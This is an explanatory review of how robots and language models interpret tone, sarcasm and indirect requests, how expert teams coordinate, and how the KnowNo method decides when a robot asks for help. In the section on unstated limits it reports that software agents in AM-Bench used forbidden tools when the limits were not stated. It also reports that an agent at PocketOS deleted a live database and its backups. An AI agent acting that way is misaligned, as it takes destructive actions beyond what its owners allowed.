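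### Which word the speaker stressed

The meaning of "I didn't say she stole the money" depends on whether the speaker stresses "I", "she" or "money". In *StressTest*, Yosha, Maimon and Adi (2025) had an actor record sentences like this with different words stressed. Speech models then had to choose between two possible meanings, so guessing would be right half the time.

| System | Correct |
|---|---|
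| People | 92.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the sound | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o audio, from the sound | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, from a transcript with the stressed words marked | 83.4% |

Most of the other speech models were close to 50%. The last row is the most useful for robot builders, because it shows that a transcript can keep some of the tone if another program detects the stress and marks it. The planner then receives different text for "Put THIS there" and "Put this THERE". But somebody has to decide in advance which features of the voice to mark.

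Yosha and colleagues also trained an open speech model on about 17,000 artificial recordings, which raised its score from 53.2% to 86.2%. This suggests that a lack of suitable examples was probably a large part of the problem.

A language model can guess from text alone, with limited accuracy, which words a speaker is likely to stress. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) tested this on audiobooks. Text models of various sizes and designs all reached about the same accuracy, which suggests that the text itself limited them. Speech models did better, and when two people read the same passage differently, their predictions followed the reader in the recording. A kitchen robot that has only the words "put this there" can't tell whether the person is correcting its choice of pan or of shelf.

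### When the words and the tone disagree

Most orders contain no emotional words, so any sign of annoyance or alarm has to come from the voice. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested six models on neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock", which actors had spoken with various emotions. Given both the recording and the transcript, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right emotion 41.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. When the words suggested one emotion and the voice another, as in sarcasm, it scored 42.6%, barely above the 39.0% it would get by always choosing the most common answer.

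A robot needs to respond suitably to a speaker's tone, not just name the emotion. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) asked models to pick the reply that suited the speaker's tone. Each remark came in two versions with the same words but different tones, and each version called for a different reply. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly only 65.3% of the time, even when prompted to attend to tone. It reached 91.0% when it received both versions together and had to match them to the replies. It could evidently detect the difference, but often failed to act on it when it had just one recording, which is all a robot gets.

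People found this hard too, with a median score of 63%. Their median was 90% on longer conversations in which the right reply depended on when the speaker became frustrated, while no model scored above 54.5% on these when it received one conversation at a time. People find a change in someone's voice easier to interpret than a single remark from a stranger. A household robot may listen to the same person all day, so it could in principle use such changes, but these models couldn't.

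In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) gave six models recordings along with text that contradicted the voice, such as text that called a female speaker a man. On average, the models followed the text 78% of the time. To find the cause, the researchers examined one model, Qwen2-Audio, in detail. A simple classifier could identify the speaker's gender from the model's internal signals with perfect accuracy, so the information was present, but the text had about 18 times as much influence on the answer. When the researchers partly blocked the model's access to the false claim as it wrote, the share of answers that followed the text fell from 100% to 38%.

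*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) found that models tended to follow written text over conflicting spoken words, even when instructed to follow the audio. Designers who supply a transcript along with the sound, hoping to get the benefits of both, may therefore need to do more than tell the model which to trust.

Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, measured how far words and tone diverged in scripted emotional sentences, television dialogue and online opinion videos. In all three, models that received the audio were more likely to name the wrong emotion when the mismatch was greater. Simpler classifiers trained on measurements of the same words and voices didn't have this problem, so it probably comes from how the larger models combine words and voice.

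### Sarcasm

When a robot drops a plate and someone says "Great job", the robot shouldn't take it as praise. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) gives an example in which Google's Gemini made this kind of mistake, taking a remark literally and replying with misplaced enthusiasm.

Models also make the opposite mistake. In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen models on English sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy. For the larger model, adding sound to the transcript of the English lines reduced missed sarcastic lines by 7.5% of the whole sample but increased false alarms by 9.8%. The false alarms tended to have high pitch and irregular pauses, although the sarcastic English lines were lower in pitch than the sincere ones. When the researchers changed only the pitch and pauses of sincere lines, the models labeled up to 60% of them sarcastic. The same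 changes misled Gemini 3 Flash.

A frightened person may speak in a high voice with odd pauses, as in "Put... this... over there!" A robot that treats this way of speaking as a sign of joking could dismiss a real emergency.

Specialized sarcasm detectors do worse on spontaneous speech than on scripted speech. *ProSarc* (Singh, Sood and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 score of 75.3 on sitcom lines and 62.9 on spontaneous speech. F1 combines missed sarcasm and false alarms into one number out of 100. A robot shouldn't ignore an order only because a detector labels it sarcastic. If the order is odd enough to be a joke, it is safer for the robot to ask whether the speaker means it.

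### Why a face is weak evidence of a feeling

If the tone is unclear, a robot could also look at the speaker's face. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published a large review of how reliably an emotion produces the expression people associate with it, and how often that expression appears without the emotion. Adults scowled in only about 30% of the cases in which they were angry, and they also scowled when they were concentrating or had heard a bad joke.

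Suppose a cook is angry 5% of the time, scowls during 30% of that time, and also scowls 5% of the rest of the time because cooking takes concentration. Then the probability that a scowling cook is angry is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.30}{0.05 \times 0.30 + 0.95 \times 0.05} = 0.24$$

A robot that took every scowl for anger would be wrong about three times in four, even if its camera software detected scowls perfectly.

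Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and some other emotion researchers thought the review was too pessimistic. They replied that it concentrated on six emotions and a few stereotyped faces, and that people convey much more through subtler expressions, posture and voice. In 2021 Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used software to look for 16 facial expressions in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each expression tended to occur in particular settings, such as weddings or fireworks displays, and about 70% of these associations held across 12 regions of the world.

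Barrett objected that the software had learned its labels from human raters, and that nobody knew what the people in the videos had felt. That objection seems right. The study is good evidence that expressions vary with the situation in similar ways around the world, but using a robot to detect whether a particular cook is angry also requires evidence linking expressions to feelings. A meta-analysis from the same year, by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, found that most people who felt one of the six emotions didn't show the full expression that was supposed to go with it.

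### Expressions as feedback on what the robot did

A robot can learn from a facial expression without identifying the emotion behind it. If a person winces just as the robot reaches for a glass, the robot only has to estimate whether reaching for it was a mistake.

Yuchen Cui and colleagues tested this idea in 2020 with a system called EMPATHIC. People watched a simulated taxi driving badly and had a financial stake in how well it did. A neural network learned to connect their facial reactions with the rewards and penalties the taxi received. It could then rank events in the game from recorded faces, and it used live reactions to improve the taxi's driving. When applied to people watching a robot arm, it also helped distinguish better movements from worse ones. In 2022 Maia Stiber, Russell Taylor and Chien-Ming Huang used people's facial responses to detect a robot's errors during physical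 tasks, and found that the method carried over to other tasks and kinds of error.

A person's tone of voice can also provide feedback, as it did for Kismet. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) proposes a way for software agents to use that tone while learning from the person, and tests it in three simulated games.

Feedback is easier to recognize than emotion, partly because the robot can ignore expressions that don't follow its actions. Suppose 20% of its actions are mistakes, and a person grimaces after 30% of the mistakes and 5% of the correct actions. The chance that the robot made a mistake is then 60% after a grimace, which is enough to justify a pause. But 70% of mistakes produce no grimace, so the robot can't treat a calm face as approval.

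The people in Cui's experiment had little to do except watch. But someone cooking while a robot works nearby may be looking at the stove when the robot makes a mistake, or may wince at a burned finger just as the robot does something right.

### What EU law allows at work

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, list anger, sadness, satisfaction and amusement among the emotions, and exclude physical states such as pain and tiredness. They also allow software to detect an obvious expression or a raised voice, as long as it doesn't infer an emotion from it.

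For a robot in a restaurant kitchen, this has roughly the following effects.

| What the robot does | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Slows down when a cook raises their voice | Allowed |
| Works from a transcript in which a cook says "I'm annoyed" | Allowed, since text isn't biometric data |
| Detects that a cook is too tired to work safely beside it | Outside the ban, since tiredness isn't an emotion |
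| Concludes from a scowl that a cook is angry | Forbidden, unless for medical or safety reasons |
| Learns from cooks' faces which of its actions they like | Unclear |

The last row is a problem for systems like EMPATHIC, which predict approval from a smile. A regulator could reasonably call that inferring satisfaction, even if the system never outputs the word "satisfied". A fixed rule that makes the robot pause when someone grimaces is legally safer, because it responds to the expression without estimating what the person feels.

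Under the European Commission's guidelines, the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not property, so an employer couldn't use it to look for signs of nervousness that might suggest a worker is stealing.

The Act generally permits emotion recognition outside work and education but classes it as high-risk, and businesses that use it normally have to tell the people affected. The restaurant's robot could therefore try to judge whether a diner is enjoying the meal, but not how the waiter is feeling.

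## How expert teams coordinate with few words

A dishwasher who has worked beside the same cook for years may never need to hear "Put this over there." By the time the cook lifts a pot off the stove, the dishwasher has cleared a space for it and stepped aside. This is *implicit coordination*, in which team members adjust to one another without asking or telling. Trained teams do a good deal without any signal, even the posture and hand signals that Murphy and Woods expected robots to use with them.

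Researchers usually extend the term "implicit coordination" to include information that someone volunteers before anyone asks, so a team can coordinate implicitly while talking a lot. Telling a cook "Counter's clear" is implicit because it leaves the cook to decide what to do. The order "Put the pot on the counter" and the question "Where do you want this?" are both explicit.

### What team members have to know

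The usual explanation is that members have a *shared mental model*, meaning they know roughly the same things about the task, who does what and who needs which information. The dishwasher has to know that the pasta is nearly done and that the cook will want to drain it by the sink. Julie Shah (2011), in *Fluid Coordination of Human-Robot Teams*, a thesis on robots as teammates, reviews experiments that support this explanation. In one, teams whose members had the same expectations about roles and strategy before a radar-tracking task communicated more efficiently during it and scored higher. In another, teams did better after members had trained in one another's jobs, presumably because they could then guess what a colleague would need next.

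### Observing what nobody says

To study coordination, researchers film a team, split the recording into events and give each event a code from a written scheme. A second person codes at least some of the same material to check that the scheme gives consistent results. In Shah's scheme, for example, a command counted as explicit if it included at least two of the action, the object and the place. "Put the arch block here" was explicit, while "Here", said with a pointing finger, was implicit.

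Coding how a team interacts during surgery is slow. *Multimodal team interactions in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Tiferes, Bisantz and colleagues) recorded six prostate operations with three cameras, the surgeon's video feed and a microphone on each team member. Each hour of surgery took 15 to 20 hours to code, so all 19.8 recorded hours would have taken 300 to 400 hours. For *A Strategic Core Role Perspective on Team Coordination* (Pasarakonda, Grote and colleagues, 2020), observers instead coded 30 real operations live on an iPad. There was room for only one observer at a time, so nobody could compare the coding of those operations with a second person's.

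Silence is especially hard to code because a word count is the same whether a nurse silently hands over the right drug or silently watches a doctor reach for the wrong one. In *Teamwork in Acute Care Teams*, Zimmermann (2022) studied medical teams that faced the same simulated emergency several times. She counted words and also measured the percentage of tasks that a team coordinated without speaking. To measure this, a researcher has to list the tasks that need coordinating and check what happened to each one, because silence can also mean that nobody knows what to do.

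### What fast teams do differently

Shah and Cynthia Breazeal had 30 pairs of people build four structures out of blocks. One person could touch only the tan blocks and the other only the colored ones. There weren't enough blocks for all four structures at once, so pairs had to take some apart to finish the rest. Half the pairs worked under time pressure, with a timer and a "best time so far" set about 20% faster than the fastest time in the pilot study.

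| Average per pair | Time pressure | No time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit communications in the third round | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| Time one partner spent idle, watching the other | 33 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Time to finish | 146 seconds | 240 seconds |

Pairs with a larger share of implicit communication tended to finish faster, with a correlation of 0.78 for the pairs under pressure and 0.44 for the others. This doesn't prove that implicit communication made them faster, because pairs who had worked out the puzzle would also have had less to ask about.

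The most important finding for robots is that partners responded to explicit commands and questions with their very next action 99% of the time, compared with 80% for implicit communications. Shah suggests that a command takes up the hearer's time because they have to drop what they are doing and pick it up again afterward, whereas an implicit communication such as "Structure 2 ready for you" can wait until their hands are free. She didn't measure this lost time, so the explanation is still a hypothesis. If it is right, a robot that treats every remark as an order to carry out at once will lose some of the advantage.

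Researchers at MIT later tested which kinds of information are worth volunteering. Thirteen teams of four moved characters around nine simulated rooms, looking for colored blocks to deliver to a tenth room. Players could see only the blocks in the room they were in and communicated by choosing messages from a menu. The easiest task required six blue blocks, and the hardest required six blocks of five colors in a fixed order.

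Overall, the teams volunteered information about ten times as often as they gave commands or asked questions. The five fastest teams volunteered information more often than the five slowest, except in the easiest task. In the hardest task, the fastest teams also sent more messages about blocks the team still needed, such as "Room A2 contains a yellow block". In the easiest task, the slowest teams sent more updates like "I am in Room A1". The result for the hardest task was not statistically significant, because its p-value was 0.039 and the researchers had set their threshold at 0.017 to account for making three comparisons.

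Teams also sent more messages as the work got harder, from 1.4 per block in the easiest task to 3.4 in the hardest. Expertise may therefore have more to do with choosing what to say before somebody has to ask than with using fewer words.

A 1990 study of aircrews by Judith Orasanu, which Shah summarizes, found a similar pattern. In effective crews, copilots volunteered more information during busy periods and captains asked for less. A captain who has just heard the altitude doesn't need to ask for it. More effective crews also did more kinds of planning. Discussing plans earlier in the flight may partly explain why a crew can talk less during a difficult landing.

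### Surgery with and without words

In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon sits at a console away from the patient and controls the robot's instruments by hand, so the robot makes no decisions. A human assistant stands at the bedside with ordinary hand tools, and both watch the same video of the inside of the patient's body. Tiferes and colleagues measured how much of their interaction was nonverbal in the six most common kinds of work.

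| Work | Share of interactions that were nonverbal |
|---|---|
| Suctioning fluid | 87% |
| Washing the area | 86% |
| Holding tissue | 70% |
| Stitching and handling needles | 65% |
| Placing a clip | 56% |
| Moving the catheter | 40% |

Many of these nonverbal events were actions rather than gestures. Assistants often started suctioning when they saw fluid, and the researchers counted this as an interaction. In 20 prostate operations, observers counted only requests, and 39% of the 1,780 were nonverbal. Much of the wordless coordination probably involves no request.

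A surgeon and an assistant can combine words and actions to coordinate holding tissue. The surgeon says "hold this" while gripping the tissue with a robotic instrument. The assistant takes hold of it with a grasper, and the surgeon says "yes" and lets go. The assistant doesn't speak, but gripping the right piece of tissue shows that they understood. Placing clips requires more talk because a misplaced clip does harm. The assistant holds the clip in position without closing it until the surgeon confirms the spot.

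The catheter is at the bottom of the table because its movements can't always be seen on the shared video. A shared view seems to matter across the whole team. *Are gestures worth a thousand words?* (2019), which covers 11 of these operations, reports that 66% of interactions between the surgeon and the assistant were nonverbal. The share was 50% between the assistant and the scrub nurse, who work face to face, and only 25% between the surgeon and the scrub nurse.

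These figures come from a few people at one hospital. Tiferes and colleagues note that some surgeons don't want an assistant to do anything unasked, so the same assistant would have to wait to be asked when working with them.

Many experienced staff in robotic surgery think that teams still need to talk. In the survey behind *Operating room communication in robotic surgery* (2019), about 82% of scrub nurses, 80% of assistants and 74% of surgeons thought that systematic spoken communication was still necessary once a team had experience. A lead surgeon quoted in *Teaching and learning robotic surgery at the dual console* said, "The ideal surgery is wordless," but a trainee at the second console learns more when the surgeon explains a movement before making it.

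Surgical teams have good reason to worry about being misunderstood. According to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, the most frequent communication problem is having to repeat something, because the people at the bedside couldn't hear the surgeon clearly or didn't know which of them the surgeon was talking to. In a study described in the review *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, each standard deviation of worse communication was associated with operations 31 minutes longer and 51 milliliters more blood loss. Difficult operations could cause both the poor communication and the bleeding, so better communication might not prevent all of the extra blood loss.

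### When somebody has to speak up

Implicit coordination depends on the team understanding the situation correctly. If everyone expects the same wrong thing, they will carry on smoothly until someone points out the mistake.

In *Speaking Up Is Related to Better Team Performance in Simulated Anesthesia Inductions* (2012), Kolbe, Burtscher and colleagues studied 31 pairs, each with an anesthesia nurse and a trainee anesthesiologist. Each pair had to deal with eight unusual events while putting a simulated patient to sleep, according to ECRI's *Speak-Up Techniques Result in Improved Outcomes in Simulated Anesthesia Induction* (2012). Pairs in which the nurse spoke up more, by questioning, correcting or clarifying what the team was doing, did better on a technical checklist. *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety*, a systematic review, reports that how much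 the nurses spoke up explained 18% of the variation in performance. How much the trainees spoke up did not predict performance.

In other medical simulations, nurses took longer to voice a first concern or suggestion when more doctors were present and when one person did more of the leading. They spoke up about as often overall, but a late warning may be no use.

People also disguise their objections. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* describes an obstetric simulation in which the team's leader made poor decisions. Junior members often hinted or said nothing, and the main reason they gave was that the patient was awake and could hear them. So a remark like "Are we happy with that dose?" may be a request to stop, which a robot would miss if it took the remark as a question about feelings.

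Most efforts to get teams to speak up train subordinates to be bolder, with mixed results. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* compares two such workshops for anesthesiologists, one of which improved speaking up while the other produced no significant change. *Maybe I'm not that approachable* argues that researchers have neglected the leader's part in keeping a team quiet. In its 13 simulations, obstetricians deliberately made errors or behaved unprofessionally at five scripted moments. Several of them later discussed what makes a leader easy to challenge.

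According to Shah's review, teams generally cope with stress by moving from explicit to implicit coordination. The evidence for speaking up mostly concerns different situations, so the two findings need not conflict. A team busy with familiar work can save time by talking less. When something happens that the plan didn't cover, members no longer know what the others expect, so they have to tell each other.

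Having one person direct everything helps only in some situations. Pasarakonda and colleagues found that difficult operations were less likely to reach their goals when the main surgeon wasn't at the center of the team's coordination. When the surgeon was at the center, difficulty made no significant difference. But unexpected events were just as harmful whether or not the surgeon was at the center.

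### Why a team's signals are hard to pass on

A person can be an expert at a task and still be a beginner at doing it with someone else. *Understanding and Modeling Teams As Dynamical Systems* (Gorman, Dunbar and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which pairs of adults tied a shoelace, each using one hand. All of them had already reached their top speed at tying their own shoes, but they were slow as pairs and needed about 20 attempts to get close to their individual speed. Their hands tended to move in sync, although tying a knot requires each hand to do something different.

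Both partners already knew how to tie shoelaces. Gorman and colleagues use results like this to argue that much of teamwork lies in how people interact, and can't be found by adding up what each member knows. If they are right, neither a new colleague nor a robot can learn a team's way of working from a manual or a data file.

A team's conversation also takes time to settle into a pattern. The same review covers three-person crews, each with a pilot, a navigator and a photographer, who flew a simulated drone through five 40-minute missions. Over the first four missions, what crew members said became more closely connected to what the crew had said much earlier. The connection weakened in the fifth mission, which had a heavier workload, as though the crew had partly gone back to being beginners. In a simulated operation, the orderly pattern of who spoke after whom broke down when a fire started.

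Zimmermann cites a 1994 report in which 44% of aviation accidents happened on a new crew's first flight together and 73% on its first day. Whether these figures show that flying with unfamiliar colleagues is dangerous depends on how many flights are first flights. If crews stayed together for three days and flew four times a day, first flights would be about 8% of all flights, and 44% of accidents would be roughly five times their share. If crews changed after every second flight, half of all flights would be first flights and the 44% would be unremarkable.

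*Team coordination dynamics* (2010) offers some evidence against keeping teams together. Three-person drone crews trained in one session and came back for another, some with the same partners and some with different ones. The researchers then introduced unexpected changes. The mixed crews coordinated more stably than the intact ones, and crews with more stable coordination dealt successfully with more of the changes.

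Everybody in the mixed crews had already learned the job. Adjusting to new partners may have taught them to coordinate in ways that didn't depend on any one person's habits. The advantage appeared only in a mathematical analysis of how coordination changed over time, not in a more traditional comparison of the crews. Still, it suggests that a robot should practice with many different people, since one that has perfectly learned a single cook's habits could work poorly with the cook's replacement.

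### Putting a robot on the team

*Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork* (Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues, 2005) tested whether a robot's body language helps people give it orders. Participants used speech and pointing to teach a humanoid robot called Leo the names of three buttons, then told it to switch them all on. For half of the participants, Leo looked at whatever they pointed to and shrugged when it didn't understand. For the rest, it mostly stared straight ahead, and nodded or shook its head only when asked a yes-or-no question.

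People took 101 seconds on average and ran into three errors with the extra cues, compared with 175 seconds and six errors without them. Leo sometimes failed to detect a pointing gesture, and the cues let people notice this immediately. If someone pointed to the blue button while Leo kept looking at the red one, they could point again or teach it the name of the red one first. People working without the cues discovered the mistake only when Leo pressed the wrong button, and then had to work out what had gone wrong.

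The comparison involved only nine people in each group, and a few very slow runs raised the second average. Participants also tried to read the staring robot's eyes, so some of the difference may come from confusion over its blank stare. False cues may be worse than no cues. In one run, Leo nodded by accident after someone named a button, and that person took longer than usual to realize that Leo hadn't learned the name.

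Leo still waited for orders, but *Improved Human-Robot Team Performance Using Chaski, A Human-Inspired Plan Execution System* (Shah, Wiken and colleagues, 2011) describes a robot that chose its own next job. Sixteen people each assembled three block structures while a robot called Nexi fetched bags of parts from around the room. Half had to order each bag, for example, "Nexi, bring me the Blue Squares." For the other half, the Chaski software picked the bag that would keep the person waiting least.

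People who gave orders spent 44 seconds idle on average, compared with 6 seconds for people working with Chaski. One person in the first group remarked, "If I asked for material out of order, it was my fault." Giving orders had left that person with all the planning. But the 38 seconds saved are only about 5% of a job that took nearly 14 minutes, and the difference in total time wasn't statistically significant. People in the Chaski group rated the robot as more trustworthy, but that was the only significant difference among 17 questionnaire statements, and chance alone would produce about one.

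Chaski shows what a robot can do with a shared mental model that people have written for it. The researchers gave the software the full plan, including how long each person or robot would take for each step. People read set phrases from a script to announce when they started and finished a step, and staff could intervene if the speech recognizer failed. Shah and colleagues say the software doesn't interpret what a person intends.

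*Taxonomy of communications in the operating room* examined how surgeons got their instruments in three heart and chest operations. Of 68 instruments, the assistant handed over 47 by correctly predicting what the surgeon needed, and the surgeon asked aloud for 23. (These add up to 70, so at least one count is slightly off.) The assistant made one wrong prediction, and nobody used a specific gesture. Designers of robots that hand instruments to surgeons have often assumed that surgeons ask by speaking or gesturing, but a robot that only followed requests would have handed over about a third of these instruments.

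*An eye-tracking based robotic scrub nurse* describes a robot that delivers the instrument the surgeon selects by looking. With the robot present, surgeons made fewer spoken requests to the human nurse, while social conversation stayed about the same. They also thanked the nurse 1.7 times per session instead of 5, because the nurse was handing over fewer instruments. The surgeon still has to order each instrument from the robot, which means deciding what comes next and looking away from the patient to select it.

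The best test of a machine as a full team member again used the drone task. In 2018, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir, Nancy Cooke and Christopher Myers compared crews whose pilot was a computer program, a novice or a trained experimenter. Crews with the program did about as well overall as those with a novice but photographed each target less efficiently. Crews with the trained experimenter did best. In related work, Demir, McNeese and Cooke found that people and the program passed each other less information than members of all-human crews did, both when asked and unprompted.

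That program could handle only simple, carefully worded text messages. A current language model could easily handle the wording, but it wouldn't automatically infer that the photographer needs the drone's altitude before the next target, or that the same message will be useless ten seconds later.

People also divide work differently when a robot is on the team. In a study by Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), people dividing up work were more likely to give themselves a disproportionate share if their team included a robot than if it was all human. A robot that waits to be given work may therefore be left idle for a long time.

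### What a robot has to track

To clear the counter before the cook turns around, as the dishwasher does, a robot would need to keep track of several things that no order contains.

- **The plan, and how far along it is.** Chaski received this from its programmers. A kitchen robot would have to infer from a pot of boiling pasta that somebody will soon want the colander.
- **What each person can do, and how fast.** In Chaski's experiment, a person could fetch a bag in 15 to 30 seconds and the robot needed 65 to 120. A slow robot has to start early.
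- **What each person can see.** If there is water on the floor behind the cook, the robot should say so. If the cook is already looking at it, the robot should fetch a cloth.
- **What people are about to do.** *Is high-quality robotic surgery a solo performance by the console surgeon?* points out that a bedside assistant has to predict the surgeon's next movement from a flat picture just to stay out of the way.
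- **How soon a remark needs a response.** "Move the pan" usually means now. "The pan's nearly done" lets the robot finish drying the plate.
- **How much unasked help this person wants.** Some cooks, like some surgeons, would rather have none.
- **What people will read into its own movements.** A robot that turns its head toward the wrong pan gives the cook a chance to correct it. One that nods at random misleads.

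The robot also has to notice when any of this stops being true. If the cook throws out the pasta and starts again, following the old plan is worse than having no plan, so the robot should say what it was about to do.

A robot that can do all this will often act without an order, which makes it harder to test. Obedience was tested by checking whether a different order produced a different act, but here there is no order to change. A tester could instead change what the partner knows. For example, the tester could place the same puddle behind the cook in one trial and in plain view in another, then check whether the robot warns the cook only in the first case.

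## Working out what was left unsaid, and when to ask

Even a robot that only follows orders has to work out what people want, because people rarely put everything they mean into words. "Can you get me a coffee?" is literally a question about the robot's abilities, but it is meant as a request, so a robot that only answers "Yes" has misunderstood it.

### Indirect requests

Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017) found in experiments that people tend to phrase orders to robots indirectly, especially in situations governed by social convention.

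The British philosopher Paul Grice explained how hearers cope with this in a 1975 essay. He thought people in a conversation normally assume they are cooperating, and that a cooperative speaker follows four maxims: say what you have grounds to believe (Quality), say as much as the hearer needs (Quantity), be relevant (Relation), and be clear and brief (Manner). If a remark seems to break a maxim, the hearer looks for another meaning that fits. Suppose the cook has watched the robot carry coffee all morning and then asks whether it can bring one. The cook already knows that it can, so the question must be a request.

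Briggs and Scheutz, in *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond Appropriately*, turned this into rules for a robot. Each rule links a form of words, in a given context, to a literal meaning and an intended one. "Can you stop?" literally means that the speaker wants to know whether the robot can stop, but the intended meaning is that the speaker wants it to stop. The rule also includes a score for how rude the wording is, and adding "please" changes only this score.

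If someone asks a busy robot, "Could you grab me a glass of water?", the words are both a question about whether it can and a request for water. The robot keeps both meanings because its reply may have to deal with both.

| Strategy | Reply | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only the intended request | "Sorry, I'm busy." | Doesn't reveal whether the robot could do it later |
| Answer the literal question, then the request | "Yes. Sorry, I'm busy." | Sounds like an acceptance that the robot then takes back |
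| The same, but mark the contrast | "Yes, but I'm busy now." | Longer than it needs to be if the person is in a hurry |
| Work out both answers, then choose what to say | Depends on the situation | The robot has to judge whether politeness or speed matters more |

Briggs and Scheutz built the third strategy and left the fourth for later. They made an exception for questions like "Would you mind getting off my foot?", where the robot should just move. In their demonstration, a small humanoid robot was turning when a person asked, "Can you stop?" It said "Yes" and stopped. One scripted conversation shows that the rules work together, but it doesn't show how many real requests they would cover.

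Fixed rules also miss requests and answers that have no standard wording. *A Hybrid Architectural Approach to Understanding and Appropriately Generating Indirect Speech Acts* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2013) therefore combines them with reasoning about the speaker's plans, which lets a robot interpret an action as an answer. For example, if the robot asks whether someone wants coffee and they hold out a cup, it can infer that they do.

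### Limits nobody mentions

A person who asks a robot for coffee doesn't add "and don't break the vase on the way", because under Grice's maxim of Quantity, speakers leave out what the hearer should already know. The robot therefore can't treat silence about the vase as permission to break it.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how software agents behave when nobody states the limits. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a folder, and gave them to five models, each running in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with tools and carries out its actions). The agents finished 77.0% of runs when the limits were stated, and almost always respected them. They finished 77.5% when the limits were left out, but respected them in none of those finished runs.

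The zero is less bad than it looks, because an agent can't follow a rule that exists only in its owner's head, and the researchers had deliberately put forbidden tools within reach. But a careful employee would ask before doing some of the forbidden things, such as opening a store of login details.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, a company with a system that car-rental businesses relied on. An agent reportedly working on a task in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing, deleted the live database and its backups. A human engineer would hardly have needed a warning against deleting them.

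### Four defects in an order

Sometimes common sense isn't enough because the order itself has a defect. The right response depends on which defect it is.

| Defect | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous reference | "Wash the blue cup," when there are two | Ask which one, or wash both |
| Missing detail | "Organize the bookshelf" | See how the other shelves are arranged, then ask if that doesn't help |
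| False premise | "Bring me the milk," when there isn't any | Look for it, then say there is none |
| Conflicting orders | One resident wants the window open and another wants it shut | Follow whoever has authority over it, or tell both about the conflict |

*ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, gives the example of a humanoid robot that should notice it doesn't know whether to sort a bookshelf by genre or by author.

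A robot that treats every problem with an order as an ambiguous reference will handle false premises badly. If it can only choose among the things it sees, it will respond to a request for milk when there is no milk by offering juice or cream. Current robot models may not even offer an alternative, since some of those in the tests described earlier reacted comparatively little to the name of an absent object. It is therefore safer for the planner to check that each object in the order exists before passing the order to a VLA.

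Milk that the robot can't see may be behind the juice, so the robot should open the fridge and move things before reporting that there is none. It should also say where it looked, since the person may know about a second fridge.

Two orders from the same person can conflict. Usually the later one replaces the earlier one, as when someone asks for tea and then changes it to coffee. But if the owner once said "Never open the oven while it's on" and now says "Check on the cake", the new order probably doesn't cancel the old one. The robot could look through the oven door or ask the owner.

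Asking helps with all four defects, but the question has to fit the defect. MIGU's yes-or-no question about what a person was pointing at works when the robot has to choose between two bottles, but it wouldn't help a robot that doesn't know how to arrange a bookshelf.

### KnowNo

A robot also needs a way to decide when it is unsure enough to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method that uses past cases to set how unsure the robot must be before it asks.

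1. The developers collect past cases, each with a scene, an order and the correct next step. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. For each case, a language model writes four possible next steps, labeled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability.
3. The developers record the probability that the model gave to the correct answer in each case. They set a threshold that the desired share of these probabilities, say 85%, meets or exceeds.
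4. When a new order arrives, the robot generates options in the same way and keeps every one that meets the threshold.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

With $N$ past cases and an acceptable error rate of $\epsilon$, the threshold is the $k$th highest of the recorded probabilities, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil = \lceil 401 \times 0.85 \rceil = 341$$

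So 341 of the 400 correct answers scored at or above the threshold. Ren and colleagues actually used a slightly stricter setting, to be 99% sure that a threshold from one set of 400 cases would be good enough for all later orders.

Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and someone says, "Throw out the old soup." The fridge has three containers, and the model gives the lentil soup 0.55, the chicken soup 0.38 and the vegetable stock 0.07. The first two meet the threshold, so the robot asks, "The lentil soup or the chicken soup?" If the threshold were 0.40, only the lentil soup would remain and the robot would throw it out. If it were 0.60, no option would remain, so the robot would ask.

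KnowNo guarantees that the options the robot keeps will include the correct step in at least 85% of new cases. If the person then picks that step, the robot has the right plan. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. GPT-3.5, for example, favored the letters D and E over A and B regardless of what they stood for. KnowNo still met its target with GPT-3.5, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with a better model.

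The guarantee has conditions, and a home could easily break them.

- New orders must resemble the past cases. A threshold from one family's kitchen may be wrong for another's.
- The language model must receive an accurate description of the scene. If the camera misses the chicken soup, it won't be among the options.
- The person must answer correctly.
- The robot must be able to carry out the step it chooses.

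The target is also an average over all orders, so a robot could meet it while choosing correctly for 95% of orders to fetch things and 40% of orders about medicine, if orders about medicine were rare enough.

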